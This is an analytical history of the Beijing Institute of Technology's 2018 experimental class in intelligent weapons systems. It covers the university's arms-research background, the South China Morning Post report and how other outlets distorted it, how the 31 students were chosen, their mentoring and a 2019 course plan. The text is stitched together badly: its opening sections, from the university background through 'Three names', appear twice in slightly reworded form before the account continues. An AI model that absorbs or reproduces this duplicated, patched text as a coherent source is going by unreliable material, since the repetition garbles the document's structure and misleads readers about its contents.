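# The Beijing Institute of Technology's 2018 Experimental Programme in Intelligent Weapons Systems

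## The university and the 2018 announcement

The experimental programme in intelligent weapons systems was a four-year undergraduate course at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), a Chinese university with a long record in arms research. In autumn 2018 it took in 31 students straight from secondary school to learn to design weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese universities call such a group an experimental class (*shiyanban*), a small selected class with its own teaching plan that often serves as the pilot for a new degree. Most of what readers outside China know about the class comes from one November 2018 newspaper story. BIT has since published teaching papers that appear to describe the same students, but under other names.

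### BIT and Chinese arms research

BIT dates its foundation to 1940, when the Chinese Communist Party opened an Academy of Natural Sciences at Yan'an, its wartime base in the north-west. In its 2019 application to open a new degree (*普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表*), BIT calls the academy the first university of science and engineering that the Party founded. The institution was called the Beijing Industrial College before it took its present name. BIT answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose remit includes the defence industry.

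The university gives two different ages for its weapons research. An English-language profile, BIT's *Weapon Science and Technology*, traces the subject to two engineering departments of 1940 and calls it the earliest specialty in China to support the equipment of the People's Liberation Army. A postgraduate teaching plan, BIT's *兵器科学与技术* (2016), puts the start in the early 1950s. The later date fits the history of the school that BIT's papers connect with the experimental class. According to BIT's *School of Mechatronical Engineering* (2023), that school grew out of a mechanical department of 1954. (Mechatronics combines mechanical engineering with electronics and control.)

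BIT's standing is less in doubt. Its weapons discipline ranked first in the national assessments of 2008 and 2012 and later received the top grade, A+. In 2017 the state added the discipline to its list of first-class disciplines. Its work ranges from explosives and warheads to launch systems and precision strike. The 2016 postgraduate plan included target recognition, guidance and "smart and intelligent" munitions, so the 2018 programme brought undergraduates into a field where BIT already had researchers.

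Many BIT graduates go to work for arms makers. Four of the five largest employers of its 2018 bachelor's graduates were state defence groups, according to the university's report on undergraduate teaching for that year. One was China North Industries Group, or Norinco, which makes weapons for the army and took part in launching the class. Students on the weapons degrees are more likely to enter defence work. The share who did so rose from 64% in 2010 to 85% in 2018, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *多学科交叉融合的国防拔尖人才培养模式改革与实践*, an application for a national teaching prize.

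### Seven degrees in four schools

BIT's administrators thought the university's own structure hindered the training of weapons engineers. Wang (2020) wrote in *多学科交叉融合的兵器类工程人才培养模式探索与实践*, the final report of a teaching-reform project, that BIT's seven undergraduate weapons degrees were split among four schools: mechatronical engineering, aerospace, mechanical and vehicle engineering, and information. Wang judged that these divisions seriously held back the training of inventive engineers. A guided munition needs a warhead, an airframe, sensors and a control system, and a student who stays inside one school may learn only one of these properly. Wang and colleagues later complained that course content was narrow and that courses did not lead into one another.

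The 2022 prize application credits the idea for a remedy to Wang Xiaofeng, who was the vice-president in charge of undergraduate teaching. Under the university Party committee's decision 58 of 2017, BIT created a weapons discipline special zone, a unit that cuts across the schools. The Chinese term, *tequ*, is also used for the special economic zones where China first tried out market reforms, and the principle is similar in that ordinary rules can be relaxed inside the zone. The zone received its own admissions quota, independent of any school or discipline, and with permission it could recruit students itself. It could also depart from the university's standard teaching plans and keep its own channel into postgraduate study.

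The programme was meant both to join up the old weapons subjects and to connect them with newer fields, of which Wang names microelectronics, AI and brain science.

In 2017 the Chinese government issued its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to The Register's *Chinese teen braniacs are being trained to build new AI weapons*, the plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make scientific breakthroughs and use AI across industry by 2025, and lead the world by 2030. BIT cited the plan in its 2019 application as a reason to open a degree in unmanned systems.

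It is harder to judge how far the zone broke down the barriers between schools, because the praise for it comes from people who were reporting on their own reform or applying for a prize. However, BIT's *2021年北京理工大学兵器科学与技术学科特区推荐免试攻读研究生面试名单* (2020) lists the students whom the zone would interview for postgraduate places that required no entrance examination. There are only 15, but they come from eight schools, and their degrees include aircraft design, vehicle engineering, automation and chemical engineering. So by 2020 the zone was drawing candidates from well beyond the four schools that held the weapons degrees.

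### Intelligent and autonomous weapons

An intelligent weapon uses AI for some part of its work, such as sensing, navigation, target recognition or coordination with other weapons. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If an officer picks out a ship and a missile uses image recognition to stay on it, the missile is intelligent but not autonomous. If the same missile searches an area and selects which ship to hit, it is autonomous. Much of the engineering is the same, which is one reason people confuse the two terms.

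In the 2019 application, BIT defines an intelligent unmanned system as one that can move over a wide area, carries a payload for a set task, and is controlled with the support of AI and big data. It adds that such a system can complete its mission autonomously in place of people, in settings such as geological surveys, counter-terrorism and rescue, disaster sites and work in harsh conditions. This definition covers autonomy over the mission as a whole but leaves open whether an armed system may choose its own target. BIT does say that graduates should be aware of the legal and ethical problems the technology may cause.

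So the title of the 2018 programme does not show whether its students were to build autonomous weapons.

### The launch and the newspaper story

The Register reported that BIT launched the programme at an event at Norinco's headquarters. The date usually given is 28 October 2018. BIT's teaching report for that year mentions neither the event nor the class, although it includes employment figures up to 31 October and details as minor as the football team's results. Most of the report covers the previous academic year, so the omission proves little, but the report does not confirm the date.

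The news spread abroad through Stephen Chen's *China’s brightest children are being recruited to develop AI ‘killer bots’*, which the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published on 8 November 2018. Chen, reporting from Beijing, drew on several kinds of source, some more trustworthy than others.

Chen credits the basic facts to BIT's website: the programme's name, its four-year length, the 27 boys and four girls, their ages ("all aged 18 and under"), and the pool of more than 5,000 candidates. A BIT professor who took part in the screening, and who asked Chen not to name him, described what the selectors wanted, including patriotism and a passion for new weapons. His account is first-hand, but nobody else can check it. The newspaper's own framing includes the description of the students as the world's youngest AI weapons scientists, the view that the launch shows how much weight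 BIT puts on military AI, and the "killer bots" of the headline. The picture at the top of the story is unrelated to BIT. It is a still from *Slaughterbots*, a film that campaigners made to argue for arms control.

The original Chinese notice has not been found. BIT's *部分新闻媒体报道* (2022), the university's list of press and web reports on its training of weapons students, has twelve entries on the special zone. Most are about seminars and lectures, and none is a launch notice. Without the notice, nobody can compare Chen's figures with BIT's own, and the programme's Chinese name remains a guess. The most natural Chinese for "Experimental programme for intelligent weapons systems" is *zhineng wuqi xitong shiyanban*, but other Chinese names could be translated the same way.

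Within days other outlets had rewritten the story and changed some of its facts. Computing's *China recruits "patriotic" teenagers to work on AI weapons* refers to "all of the 27 students", but Chen had reported 27 boys and four girls. Business Insider's *China is said to be recruiting an elite group of 'patriotic' kids* has the right total but describes the recruits as "all under 18", as does The Register. Chen had written 18 and under. Because 18 is the age of adulthood in China and a common age for leaving school, the change turns a class that could include any number of adults into one made up entirely of minors.

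Computing also made a larger change, to the subject of the course. It said the students would work on "autonomous armaments", although nothing in the programme's title supports that.

These reports repeat one source, so they are poor evidence that the original story was right, even when many of them give the same figure. They are more useful as a record of details from Chen's story. For example, *China recruits 31 ‘patriotic’ teens for training in AI weapons program* (2018), on the Philippine site Inquirer Technology, mentions the plan to give every student two mentors and credits the South China Morning Post.

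### Three names

BIT's later papers mention two experimental classes with names similar to "intelligent weapons systems", but none with that exact name. In its degree application of July 2019, BIT states that the School of Mechatronical Engineering founded an experimental class in *intelligent unmanned systems* in 2018, drew up a teaching plan, selected good students and began teaching them. In March 2020, Wang reported that BIT had started an experimental class in *intelligent electromechanical systems* to build a reserve of talent for national defence and for fields that serve both military and civilian needs.

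These two were probably the same class. BIT presented the unmanned-systems class as the groundwork for a new degree, "intelligent unmanned systems technology". Wang wrote that the university had won approval for that degree on the basis of the special zone and the electromechanical class. A single class with two names is a much simpler explanation than two classes that led to the same degree, with each paper leaving one of them out. The word for "electromechanical", *jidian*, also appears in the Chinese name of the School of Mechatronical Engineering, so "electromechanical systems" may just be the school's label for its own class.

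Whether this was also the class in Chen's story is less certain. The year matches, and so does the kind of class: selected undergraduates, a separate teaching plan and a defence purpose. BIT filed the new degree under weapons in the national catalogue of subjects, even though its title does not mention them. The link with Norinco recurs as well. BIT expected the degree to produce 30 graduates a year and forecast that ten of them would go to Norinco, more than to any other employer. (The planned intake of 30 is close to the 31 of 2018, but 30 is an ordinary size for a class, so I would not lean on it.)

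## The university and the 2018 announcement

The experimental programme in intelligent weapons systems was a four-year undergraduate course at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), a Chinese university with a long record in arms research. In autumn 2018 it admitted 31 students straight from secondary school to train them to design weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese universities use the term experimental class, or *shiyanban*, for a small selected class with its own teaching plan, which often serves as the pilot for a new degree. Most of what readers outside China know about the BIT class comes from one newspaper story published in November 2018. BIT has since published teaching papers that appear to describe the same group under other names.

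### BIT and Chinese arms research

BIT dates its foundation to 1940, when the Chinese Communist Party opened an Academy of Natural Sciences at Yan'an, its wartime base in the north-west. In its *普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表* (2019), the form Chinese universities use to apply to open a new degree, BIT calls itself the first university of science and engineering that the Party founded. It was later called the Beijing Industrial College before taking its present name. It reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose responsibilities include the defence industry.

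The university gives two different ages for its weapons research. An English-language profile, BIT's *Weapon Science and Technology*, traces the subject to two engineering departments of 1940 and calls it the earliest specialty in China to support the equipment of the People's Liberation Army. A postgraduate teaching plan, BIT's *兵器科学与技术* (2016), puts the start in the early 1950s. The later date fits the history of the school that BIT's papers connect with the experimental class. According to BIT's *School of Mechatronical Engineering* (2023), that school grew out of a mechanical department of 1954. (Mechatronics combines mechanical engineering with electronics and control.)

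There is less doubt about BIT's standing. Its weapons discipline ranked first in the national assessments of 2008 and 2012, later received the top grade of A+, and was added to the state's list of first-class disciplines in 2017. The discipline ranges from explosives and warheads to launch systems and precision strike. The 2016 postgraduate plan included target recognition, guidance and "smart and intelligent" munitions, so the 2018 programme brought undergraduates into a field in which BIT researchers were already working.

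Many BIT graduates go to work for arms makers. According to BIT's report on undergraduate teaching for 2018, four of the five largest employers of that year's bachelor's graduates were state defence groups. One was China North Industries Group (Norinco), the arms maker that hosted the launch of the class. Defence work is more common still among students on the weapons degrees. The share who went into it rose from 64% in 2010 to 85% in 2018, according to *多学科交叉融合的国防拔尖人才培养模式改革与实践*, an application for a national teaching prize (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

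### Seven degrees in four schools

BIT's administrators thought that the university's structure hindered the training of weapons engineers. Wang (2020), in *多学科交叉融合的兵器类工程人才培养模式探索与实践*, the final report of a teaching-reform project, wrote that BIT's seven undergraduate weapons degrees were split among four schools: mechatronical engineering, aerospace, mechanical and vehicle engineering, and information. In Wang's judgement, the divisions between these schools seriously held back the training of inventive engineers. A guided munition needs a warhead, an airframe, sensors and a control system, but a student who stays inside one school may learn only one of these properly. Wang and colleagues later complained that course content was narrow and that courses did not lead into one another.

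The 2022 prize application credits the idea for a remedy to Wang Xiaofeng, who was the vice-president in charge of undergraduate teaching. Under decision 58 of 2017, issued by the university's Party committee, BIT created a weapons discipline special zone, a unit that cuts across the schools. China uses the same word, *tequ*, for the special economic zones where it first tried out market reforms, and this zone similarly allowed exceptions to the ordinary rules. It received its own admissions quota, independent of any school or discipline, and with permission it could recruit students itself. It could also depart from the university's standard teaching plans and keep its own channel into postgraduate study. BIT wanted to join up the old weapons subjects and connect them with newer fields, among which Wang names microelectronics, AI and brain science.

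National policy favoured such a move. In 2017 the Chinese government issued its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The Register's *Chinese teen braniacs are being trained to build new AI weapons* summarises the plan's goals as catching up with the leading countries by 2020, making scientific breakthroughs and using AI across industry by 2025, and leading the world by 2030. BIT cited the plan in its 2019 application as a reason to open a degree in unmanned systems.

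It is harder to judge how far the zone broke down barriers between schools, because the praise for it comes from people who were reporting on their own reform or applying for a prize. BIT's administrative document *2021年北京理工大学兵器科学与技术学科特区推荐免试攻读研究生面试名单* (2020) lists students whom the zone would interview for postgraduate places without the usual entrance examination. There are only 15, but they come from eight schools, and their degrees include aircraft design, vehicle engineering, automation and chemical engineering. By 2020, the zone was therefore drawing candidates from well beyond the four schools that held the weapons degrees.

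### Intelligent and autonomous weapons

An intelligent weapon uses AI for some part of its work, such as sensing, navigation, target recognition or coordination with other weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A missile that uses image recognition to stay on a ship chosen by an officer is intelligent but not autonomous. It would be autonomous if it were sent to search an area and its software chose which ship to hit. Much of the engineering is the same, which is one reason people conflate the two terms.

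In its 2019 application, BIT defines an intelligent unmanned system as one that can move over a wide area, carries a payload for a set task, and relies on AI and big data for its control. It adds that such a system can complete its mission autonomously in place of people, and gives as examples geological surveys, counter-terrorism and rescue, disaster sites and work in harsh conditions. The definition applies autonomy to the mission as a whole and does not specify whether an armed machine may choose its own target. BIT does ask that graduates be aware of the legal and ethical problems that the technology may cause.

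So the title of the 2018 programme does not establish whether its students were to build autonomous weapons.

### The launch and the newspaper story

The Register reported that BIT launched the programme at an event at Norinco's headquarters. The date usually given is 28 October 2018. BIT's teaching report for that year does not mention the event or the class, although it includes employment figures up to 31 October. The omission proves little, since most of the report covers the previous academic year.

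Foreign readers learned of the programme from Stephen Chen's *China’s brightest children are being recruited to develop AI ‘killer bots’*, which the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published on 8 November 2018. Chen reported from Beijing and drew on several kinds of source, some of which deserve more trust than others.

Chen credits BIT's website for the programme's name and four-year length, the selection of 27 boys and four girls, their ages ("all aged 18 and under"), and the pool of more than 5,000 candidates. The account of what the selectors wanted, including patriotism and a passion for new weapons, comes from a BIT professor who took part in the screening and asked not to be named. This testimony is first-hand, but nobody else can check it. The newspaper's own framing includes the description of the students as the world's youngest AI weapons scientists, the view that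 the launch shows how much weight BIT puts on military AI, and the phrase "killer bots" in the headline. The picture at the top of the story is unrelated to BIT and comes from *Slaughterbots*, a film that campaigners made to argue for arms control.

The original Chinese notice has not turned up. A likely place for it is BIT's *部分新闻媒体报道* (2022), a list of press and web reports on the university's training of weapons students, but none of the list's twelve entries on the special zone is a launch notice. Most are about seminars, lectures and meetings. Without the notice, nobody can compare Chen's figures with BIT's own, and the programme's Chinese name remains a guess. The most natural Chinese for "Experimental programme for intelligent weapons systems" would be *zhineng wuqi xitong shiyanban*, but other Chinese names could be translated the same way.

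Within days other outlets had rewritten the story and changed some of its facts. Computing's *China recruits "patriotic" teenagers to work on AI weapons* refers to "all of the 27 students", which is Chen's number of boys and omits the four girls. Business Insider's *China is said to be recruiting an elite group of 'patriotic' kids* has the right total but describes the recruits as "all under 18", as does The Register. Chen had written 18 and under. Because 18 is the age of adulthood in China and a common age for leaving school, the change turned a class that could include any number of adults into one made up entirely of minors.

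Computing also changed the subject of the course: the students were now to work on "autonomous armaments". Nothing in the programme's title supports that.

These reports are poor evidence that the original story was right, because they all rely on Chen's reporting. They are more useful as a record of details from his story. For example, *China recruits 31 ‘patriotic’ teens for training in AI weapons program* (2018), on the Philippine site Inquirer Technology, mentions the plan to give every student two mentors, citing the South China Morning Post.

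### Three names

BIT's 2019 degree application, 2020 reform report and 2022 prize application never use the name "intelligent weapons systems" for a class, but they do contain two similar names. In the degree application, BIT states that the School of Mechatronical Engineering founded an experimental class in *intelligent unmanned systems* in 2018, drew up a teaching plan, selected good students and began teaching them. In the reform report, Wang writes that BIT had started an experimental class in *intelligent electromechanical systems* to build up a reserve of talent for national defence and military-civilian fields, but he doesn't give the year it was founded.

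The unmanned-systems class and the electromechanical class are probably the same class. BIT presented the unmanned-systems class as groundwork for a new degree, "intelligent unmanned systems technology". Wang wrote that the university had obtained that same degree on the basis of the special zone and the electromechanical class. Two experimental classes may have led to the degree, with each paper leaving one out, but a single class with two names is a much simpler explanation. *Jidian*, the word for "electromechanical", also appears in the Chinese name of the School of Mechatronical Engineering, so "electromechanical systems" may just be the school's label for its own class.

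Whether this was also the class in Chen's story is less certain. The year matches, and so does the general design: selected undergraduates, a separate teaching plan and, in Wang's account, a defence purpose. BIT filed the new degree under weapons in the national catalogue of subjects, even though its title does not mention them. Norinco comes up again too. BIT expected the degree to produce 30 graduates a year and forecast that ten of them would go to Norinco, more than to any other employer. (The planned intake of 30 is close to the 31 of 2018, but 30 is an ordinary size for a class, so the resemblance counts for little.)

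Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that there was a 2018 class inside the special zone. BIT's list of press and web reports includes reports of a lecture and a project review for class 02921801, where "18" probably stands for the year of entry. The 2022 prize application has a figure on the outcomes of "the 2018 experimental class" but gives no fuller name, perhaps because readers at BIT would know which class was meant.

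However, the names differ, and neither of BIT's versions includes the word "weapons". None of these papers mentions the 31 students, the 5,000 candidates or the event at Norinco's headquarters, any one of which would link the class to Chen's story. BIT could also have started more than one experimental class in 2018. The word may be missing because BIT changed the name after the foreign publicity, or because it used a blunter title at the launch than on the ministry's forms, but no document records either.

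The match is therefore an inference, but a good one. If it were wrong, BIT would have to have set up two small classes for intelligent military technology in the same year, then left the one reported in the news out of its later accounts of the reform. The launch notice or a class list could still show that the match is wrong.

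## How the 31 students were chosen

According to Chen, the 27 boys and four girls were chosen from more than 5,000 candidates, an admission rate of about 0.6%. If all 5,000 had applied to the class, it was extremely hard to get into, but neither Chen nor BIT explained who they were.

### Who the 5,000 could have been

BIT's own new students were almost certainly too few to supply the more than 5,000 candidates reported. In its 2019 degree application, BIT said it had admitted 3,686 undergraduates across all subjects the previous year. That year is almost certainly 2018, because the application's figure for that year's graduates, 3,557, nearly matches the 3,553 in BIT's teaching report for 2018. Even if every new student had applied, including those who came to study law or design, the pool would have been more than 1,300 short.

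The figure must therefore include people who did not enter BIT that year. They may have been school-leavers who applied to the university and went elsewhere, or who applied to any of its weapons degrees. BIT may also have counted everyone whose examination results the selectors looked at, even those who had not heard of the class. The number could also be a mistake in the original notice or in Chen's reading of it. No source found explains the number.

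A selection ratio depends heavily on where the counting starts. The weapons discipline special zone listed 15 students for postgraduate interviews in 2020, and its office named ten of them for places. The ratio is two in three only because the count starts with a shortlist. Nobody has reported how many people applied specifically to the 2018 class, how many BIT interviewed for it or how many turned down a place.

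Girls made up 13% of the class, while women were 31% of BIT's bachelor's graduates in 2018 (1,100 of 3,553). At that rate, a class of 31 would have had nine or ten. But the graduates came from every subject, and weapons engineering may well attract fewer women than languages or law. The zone's interview list had two women among its 15 names, which is also 13%. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the class was much like others in its field. Without a breakdown of the 5,000 by sex, nobody can tell whether few girls applied or the selectors rejected more of them.

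### What the selectors wanted

The only account of the criteria comes from an unnamed professor quoted by Chen. He mentioned six qualities, two of which were compulsory: a passion for developing new weapons, which he called "a must", and patriotism. He introduced some of the others with "such as", so there may have been more.

He began by telling Chen that the students were "exceptionally bright" but that this was not enough. Ability alone would not have set them far apart at BIT, which says its 2018 admissions reached the top 2,000 candidates in 17 of China's 31 provincial-level regions. It is not known whether the class required a higher examination score than the rest of BIT.

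Creative thinking is harder to judge from an examination score. BIT's leaders had been asking for it for some time. According to a July 2016 headline in the university's list of press reports, Wang Xiaofeng, the vice-president behind the special zone, called for defence talent with a strong capacity for original innovation. A school-leaver could show some of this through a competition entry or a home-built machine, but there is no report that the selectors asked to see either.

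"Willingness to fight" is the phrase most likely to mislead an English reader. The students were going to design weapons, and nothing in the story suggests that BIT expected them to fight. The professor mentioned the phrase alongside persistence in the face of challenges, and he may have meant something similar, a readiness to struggle with hard problems, but this is a guess because his original words are not available.

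A passion for new weapons is probably the easiest of the six to test, since an interviewer can quickly find out whether a teenager knows and cares about the subject. Patriotism is much harder to test, partly because a clever candidate could learn what to say. The selectors might have relied on a school's report, a background check or the candidate's own answers, each of which would measure something different.

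No published test or scoring scheme for these qualities is known. For comparison, Beijing University of Chemical Technology's *关于组织2018-2019学年学科交叉班招生的通知*, issued in summer 2018, sets out how that university selected students for its own cross-disciplinary classes of ten to 15. Students from the 2016 and 2017 intakes could apply, generally with a grade average above 3.0. They chose a research team, the team and its school interviewed them, and the university approved the final list. The notice also asks for independent and lively thinking without explaining how to measure it, so BIT was not alone in using vague criteria. But the notice does state who was eligible and who made the decision.

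BIT may have published something similar. Chen's story cites the programme's brochure on the mentoring arrangements, but no part of it about selection has come to light. BIT's later papers mention the selection but don't describe a method. In the 2019 application the university wrote that it had selected good students, and in the 2020 reform report Wang wrote that the selection had achieved some results.

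### The qualities BIT asked for in 2022

Four years later, a prize application by Wang and colleagues described the traits BIT wanted in defence students generally. Four were traits of mind: students should be ready to take responsibility, brave enough to take risks, content with obscurity and glad to serve. The four traits of ability were grounding in theory, professional skill, practical competence and awareness of innovation. Wang and colleagues thought the traits of mind determine whom an engineer serves and the traits of ability determine how well.

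The eight traits only partly overlap with the professor's list. Creative thinking clearly corresponds to the awareness of innovation, and exceptional ability corresponds more loosely to the grounding in theory. Patriotism is not among the eight traits, but the application lists it first in BIT's "weapons spirit" of patriotism, dedication, striving and innovation. The Chinese word for striving is *fendou*, whose second character, *dou*, can mean "fight" by itself. If the professor used this word or a similar one, "willingness to fight" would be a literal translation of an ordinary Chinese term for hard work.

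Wang and colleagues have no exact equivalent of the passion for new weapons that the professor mentioned, although they do want students to commit themselves to the arms industry. He did not mention obscurity, risk or service, as they did. It is understandable to ask people whose best work may be secret to be content with obscurity, but odd when the programme had a launch event and a notice on the university's website.

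A more basic difference between the lists is that the professor described the people BIT wanted to admit, while Wang and colleagues described what its teaching should produce. They complain that earlier efforts to form the right traits of mind had been too weak. They treat responsibility and service as things a student can learn, whereas the professor expected students to arrive patriotic and enthusiastic about weapons. The two positions are compatible, since a university may look for a quality in applicants and then try to strengthen it. But the 2022 list cannot be used as a substitute for the missing entry criteria of 2018.

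### What the students said

The fullest available text of Chen's story is *China is recruiting its brightest high schoolers to build AI bots*, which an anti-militarist youth site copied from Business Insider. Its opening matches the part still readable on the newspaper's own site, so there is little reason to doubt the rest. The copy includes remarks by two of the students.

Qi Yishen, from Shandong province in eastern China, had been keen on guns and other weapons since he was a small boy and read books and magazines about them. He was also a candidate for Tsinghua University, one of China's most prestigious, but his visits to Tsinghua and BIT fell on the same day. He recalled waiting at the railway station in Beijing for a long time before going to BIT because he "couldn't resist the attraction". His father's wish that he work in the defence industry also influenced him.

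Cui Liyuan, who spoke for the students in an official statement, said they were taking a new path and doing what nobody had done before. This sounds more like a speech than a personal reason for taking the course.

Both remarks reached Chen through BIT, and universities don't usually publicise unenthusiastic recruits. Qi's story is especially flattering to BIT because he gave up a visit to Tsinghua, though apparently not an offer. Still, the details are specific and a little awkward, and a boy who grew up reading weapons magazines fits the professor's description. The other 29 students' reasons are unknown. Some may have cared more about a secure career or a place at a good university.

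### Who had the power to choose

Qi's dilemma is also the best clue to how the selection worked. When BIT wanted to interview him, he could still have ended up at Tsinghua, so unless the Tsinghua visit had some other purpose, BIT was interviewing candidates for the class before they had chosen a university. That would explain how the pool could be larger than BIT's whole intake.

The special zone's admission powers would suit this kind of recruitment. According to Wang, the university's admissions leading group, the committee in charge of student recruitment, approves the zone's separate quota and may authorise the zone to run its own admissions, provided it follows the basic procedures.

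In 2018 BIT was extending a system that admitted undergraduates to a broad group of related subjects instead of a single degree. A separate quota would have let the zone reserve places for a weapons class from the start.

But there is no proof that it did so. None of the documents found records a quota or an authorisation for the 2018 class, and BIT's 2019 application credits the School of Mechatronical Engineering, not the zone, with founding an unmanned-systems class that was probably this one. The school might have filled places supplied by the zone or interviewed candidates under BIT's ordinary admissions rules. The two items about class 02921801 in BIT's press list connect the class with the zone but do not show who recruited it. The zone's 2020 interviews do not show this either, because the candidates had entered BIT in 2017.

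### The students' ages

Much of the unease about the class came from the idea that BIT had recruited children. Chen's headline used that word, and the professor called the students "kids". Inquirer Technology's report described them as "31 of the smartest children in the country", although there is no evidence that BIT compared them with all of China's school-leavers. The anti-militarist site printed Chen's story above an advertisement for a booklet on countering military recruitment, which covers campaigns against the militarisation of young people. A reader there could easily have thought the class was meant to draw minors into the armed forces.

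Eighteen is an ordinary age to start university in China. Children there usually begin primary school at six or seven and spend 12 years at school, so most leave at about 18 or 19. BIT's other weapons degrees also take school-leavers. The 31 may be unusual only in that none was 19, and it is not known whether BIT set an age limit or happened to end up with a young group.

This reply refutes the headline but not the whole objection. "Aged 18 and under" could include some 17-year-olds, and BIT gave no breakdown. They were joining a university under a civilian ministry as students, which is different from enlisting. Even so, BIT was asking people who had not yet taken a university course to show a passion for weapons, and it hoped they would stay in the field through a doctorate and into their careers. Anyone who thinks 17 is too young for that choice will probably not be much happier with 18,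 and would have to raise the same objection to every undergraduate weapons degree that admits students from school.

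## Mentors, courses and the route to a doctorate

According to Chen's full story, which draws on the programme's brochure, each student would have two senior weapons scientists as mentors, one from academia and one from the defence industry. After a short programme of course work in the first semester, the students would choose a speciality, such as mechanical engineering, electronics or overall weapon design, and join a defence laboratory in that field for practical work. BIT expected them to go on to a doctorate after four years and eventually to lead China's AI weapons programme.

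Overall design, probably the least familiar of these specialities, is the work of deciding how the parts of a weapon fit together. For instance, a bigger battery keeps a drone in the air longer but leaves less weight for sensors and payload. The overall designer has to settle that trade-off before other engineers can design the parts.

### Two mentors

An academic mentor can teach a student how to do research, while an engineer from an arms maker knows more about what a factory can build and what the army will accept. BIT's papers confirm that the university used such pairs, but they are vaguer than the brochure. Wang wrote in his 2020 reform report that students in the special zone had one mentor inside the university and one outside. The zone's partner companies and institutes also helped to write the teaching plans. BIT and its partners first agreed what graduates should be able to do,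 then planned the courses to match.

Elsewhere in the report, Wang uses "dual mentors" more loosely, to describe BIT's hiring of experienced outside researchers as part-time teachers. A visiting engineer who lectures to a full classroom gives each student much less than a personal mentor would. Chen's story describes personal mentors, but no known source lists them or records how often they met the students.

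BIT had enough senior academics to serve as mentors. In its 2019 degree application, it named 30 teachers for the new degree in intelligent unmanned systems technology. (It entered the total as 60 because it had listed each person twice.) Of the 30, 27 were associate professors or higher, and six gave weapons systems or munitions as their research field. Industry engineers with time for first-year undergraduates would probably have been harder to find.

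Other Chinese universities run similar schemes. The University of Science and Technology Beijing's *专业培养模式* (2024), a guide to its special classes, describes a robotics class that also has dual mentors. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *AI智造拔尖创新实验班管理办法*, the rules for an experimental class in AI and manufacturing that admitted students in 2024, gives every student an academic mentor. The more distinctive feature of the BIT class is that the second mentor came from the defence industry.

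BIT also asked its students to specialise after one semester, whereas the Nanjing class studies together for three before it divides by subject. Students following BIT's 2019 plan would not yet have taken a course in circuits or mechanics when they chose. The choice may have determined their mentors and laboratory more than their courses, since the 2019 plan has no separate tracks for the specialities Chen lists.

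### Industry bases and team projects

BIT's 2019 application names two outside partners for student training bases: the 208 Institute, which develops small arms, and the Second Academy, a missile developer in the state aerospace industry. By 2022, Wang and colleagues counted more than 20 practice bases shared with arms companies. That figure covers all of BIT's weapons degrees, and it is unclear which bases the 2018 class used.

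Wang wrote that BIT had to find a way to place undergraduates in defence companies despite commercial pressures and secrecy rules. The university moved some practical work into simulation. In one exercise, students design an anti-tank warhead on a computer and simulate its effect, which avoids the danger and cost of firing real ones.

Much of the remaining practical training consisted of team projects. According to Wang, teachers help to choose a topic, write a task statement and divide up the work. The students defend their proposal before they begin, and the teachers answer questions until the project ends. BIT wanted students to learn to work systematically, cooperate and cope with pressure and failure. Wang and colleagues also describe extracurricular projects in which students form their own teams and choose their own topics.

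The 2022 prize application lists results from BIT's weapons students and their supervisors, including a legged robotic mouse, a reconnaissance vehicle that combines wheels, tracks and legs, and a system for launching and recovering a swarm of fixed-wing drones from a vehicle. A project from October 2018, the month the programme launched, was the design of a five-kilogram weapon station for a drone. None of these is credited to the 2018 class, but they give a fair idea of the kind of project BIT encouraged.

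### The course plan of 2019

No course list for the 2018 class has been found. The nearest substitute is the eight-semester plan in the 2019 application. In that application, BIT says that its 2018 experimental class in unmanned systems, probably the class in Chen's story, had done early groundwork for the degree. But BIT wrote the plan for students who would enter in 2020, and dated the form July 2019, when the 2018 class had finished its first year. The 31 students may have taken different courses, or the same ones in a different order.

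The courses in the first two years would suit almost any engineering student. Students take 21 credits of mathematics, covering calculus, linear algebra, probability and complex functions, and ten credits of physics. They also learn English, engineering drawing and programming in C. They start circuits in the second semester and mechanics in the third. The courses on forces, materials and machinery carry a total of nine credits, and those on circuits and electronics carry ten.

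Signals and control come next, with 11 credits over the fourth and fifth semesters. Signal processing separates the useful data in a drone's sensor readings from the noise. A controller then compares the drone's measured heading with the intended one and adjusts the steering to reduce the difference, many times a second. Integral transforms, covered in the earlier mathematics, help with this by turning the differential equations that describe a moving machine into algebra, which is much easier to solve.

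The fifth semester also offers an optional course in navigation and guidance, the techniques for locating a vehicle and steering it to its destination or target. The required courses add up to 147 credits and a student needs 154.5, so four of the plan's seven two-credit electives would make up the difference. A student could choose four others and graduate without taking navigation and guidance, even though BIT lists it elsewhere in the same form as one of the degree's 25 core courses.

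Students begin studying AI in the sixth semester, with one course in theory and practice and another in big data and data mining. In the seventh, they take a course, taught in English, on the coordinated control of several machines. Engineers in this field write rules for how each machine responds to its neighbours, so that a group of drones can hold a formation or divide up a search area without one operator steering them all. Students also do 80 hours of practical work in intelligent computing that semester. They spend the whole eighth semester on the graduation project.

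The 2018 students may have followed a similar plan. The lecture for class 02921801 in BIT's list of press reports was part of a research internship course, and the project review covered innovation and entrepreneurship projects. The 2019 plan includes a research internship in the fifth semester and counts its two integrated projects in unmanned systems as innovation and entrepreneurship practice. Both kinds of course are common in China, so the overlap is only weak evidence.

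### How much of the degree was AI

The four required courses named for AI, data mining, multi-machine control and intelligent computing carry ten of the 154.5 credits, or about 6.5%. Political theory, which is compulsory at Chinese universities, carries 14, and the graduation project carries 12. Mathematics and physics together carry 31, about three times as many as the AI courses.

Two electives, on intelligent detection and intelligent information processing, would raise the AI total to 14 credits for a student who took both. Some projects may also have used AI, and understanding machine learning requires the linear algebra and probability. But even on a generous count, AI was a modest part of the degree. None of the 30 teachers listed AI itself or computer science as a research field, although many worked on robots or automatic detection.

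The plan would therefore have produced engineers of unmanned machines who could use AI, who are very different from the "AI weapons scientists" in the newspaper story. This is no reason to dismiss the programme, because much of the difficulty in building an armed drone lies in sensors and control. A drone that recognises a vehicle perfectly but cannot fly steadily is useless as a weapon. Students could also specialise in AI later, in a laboratory or a doctorate.

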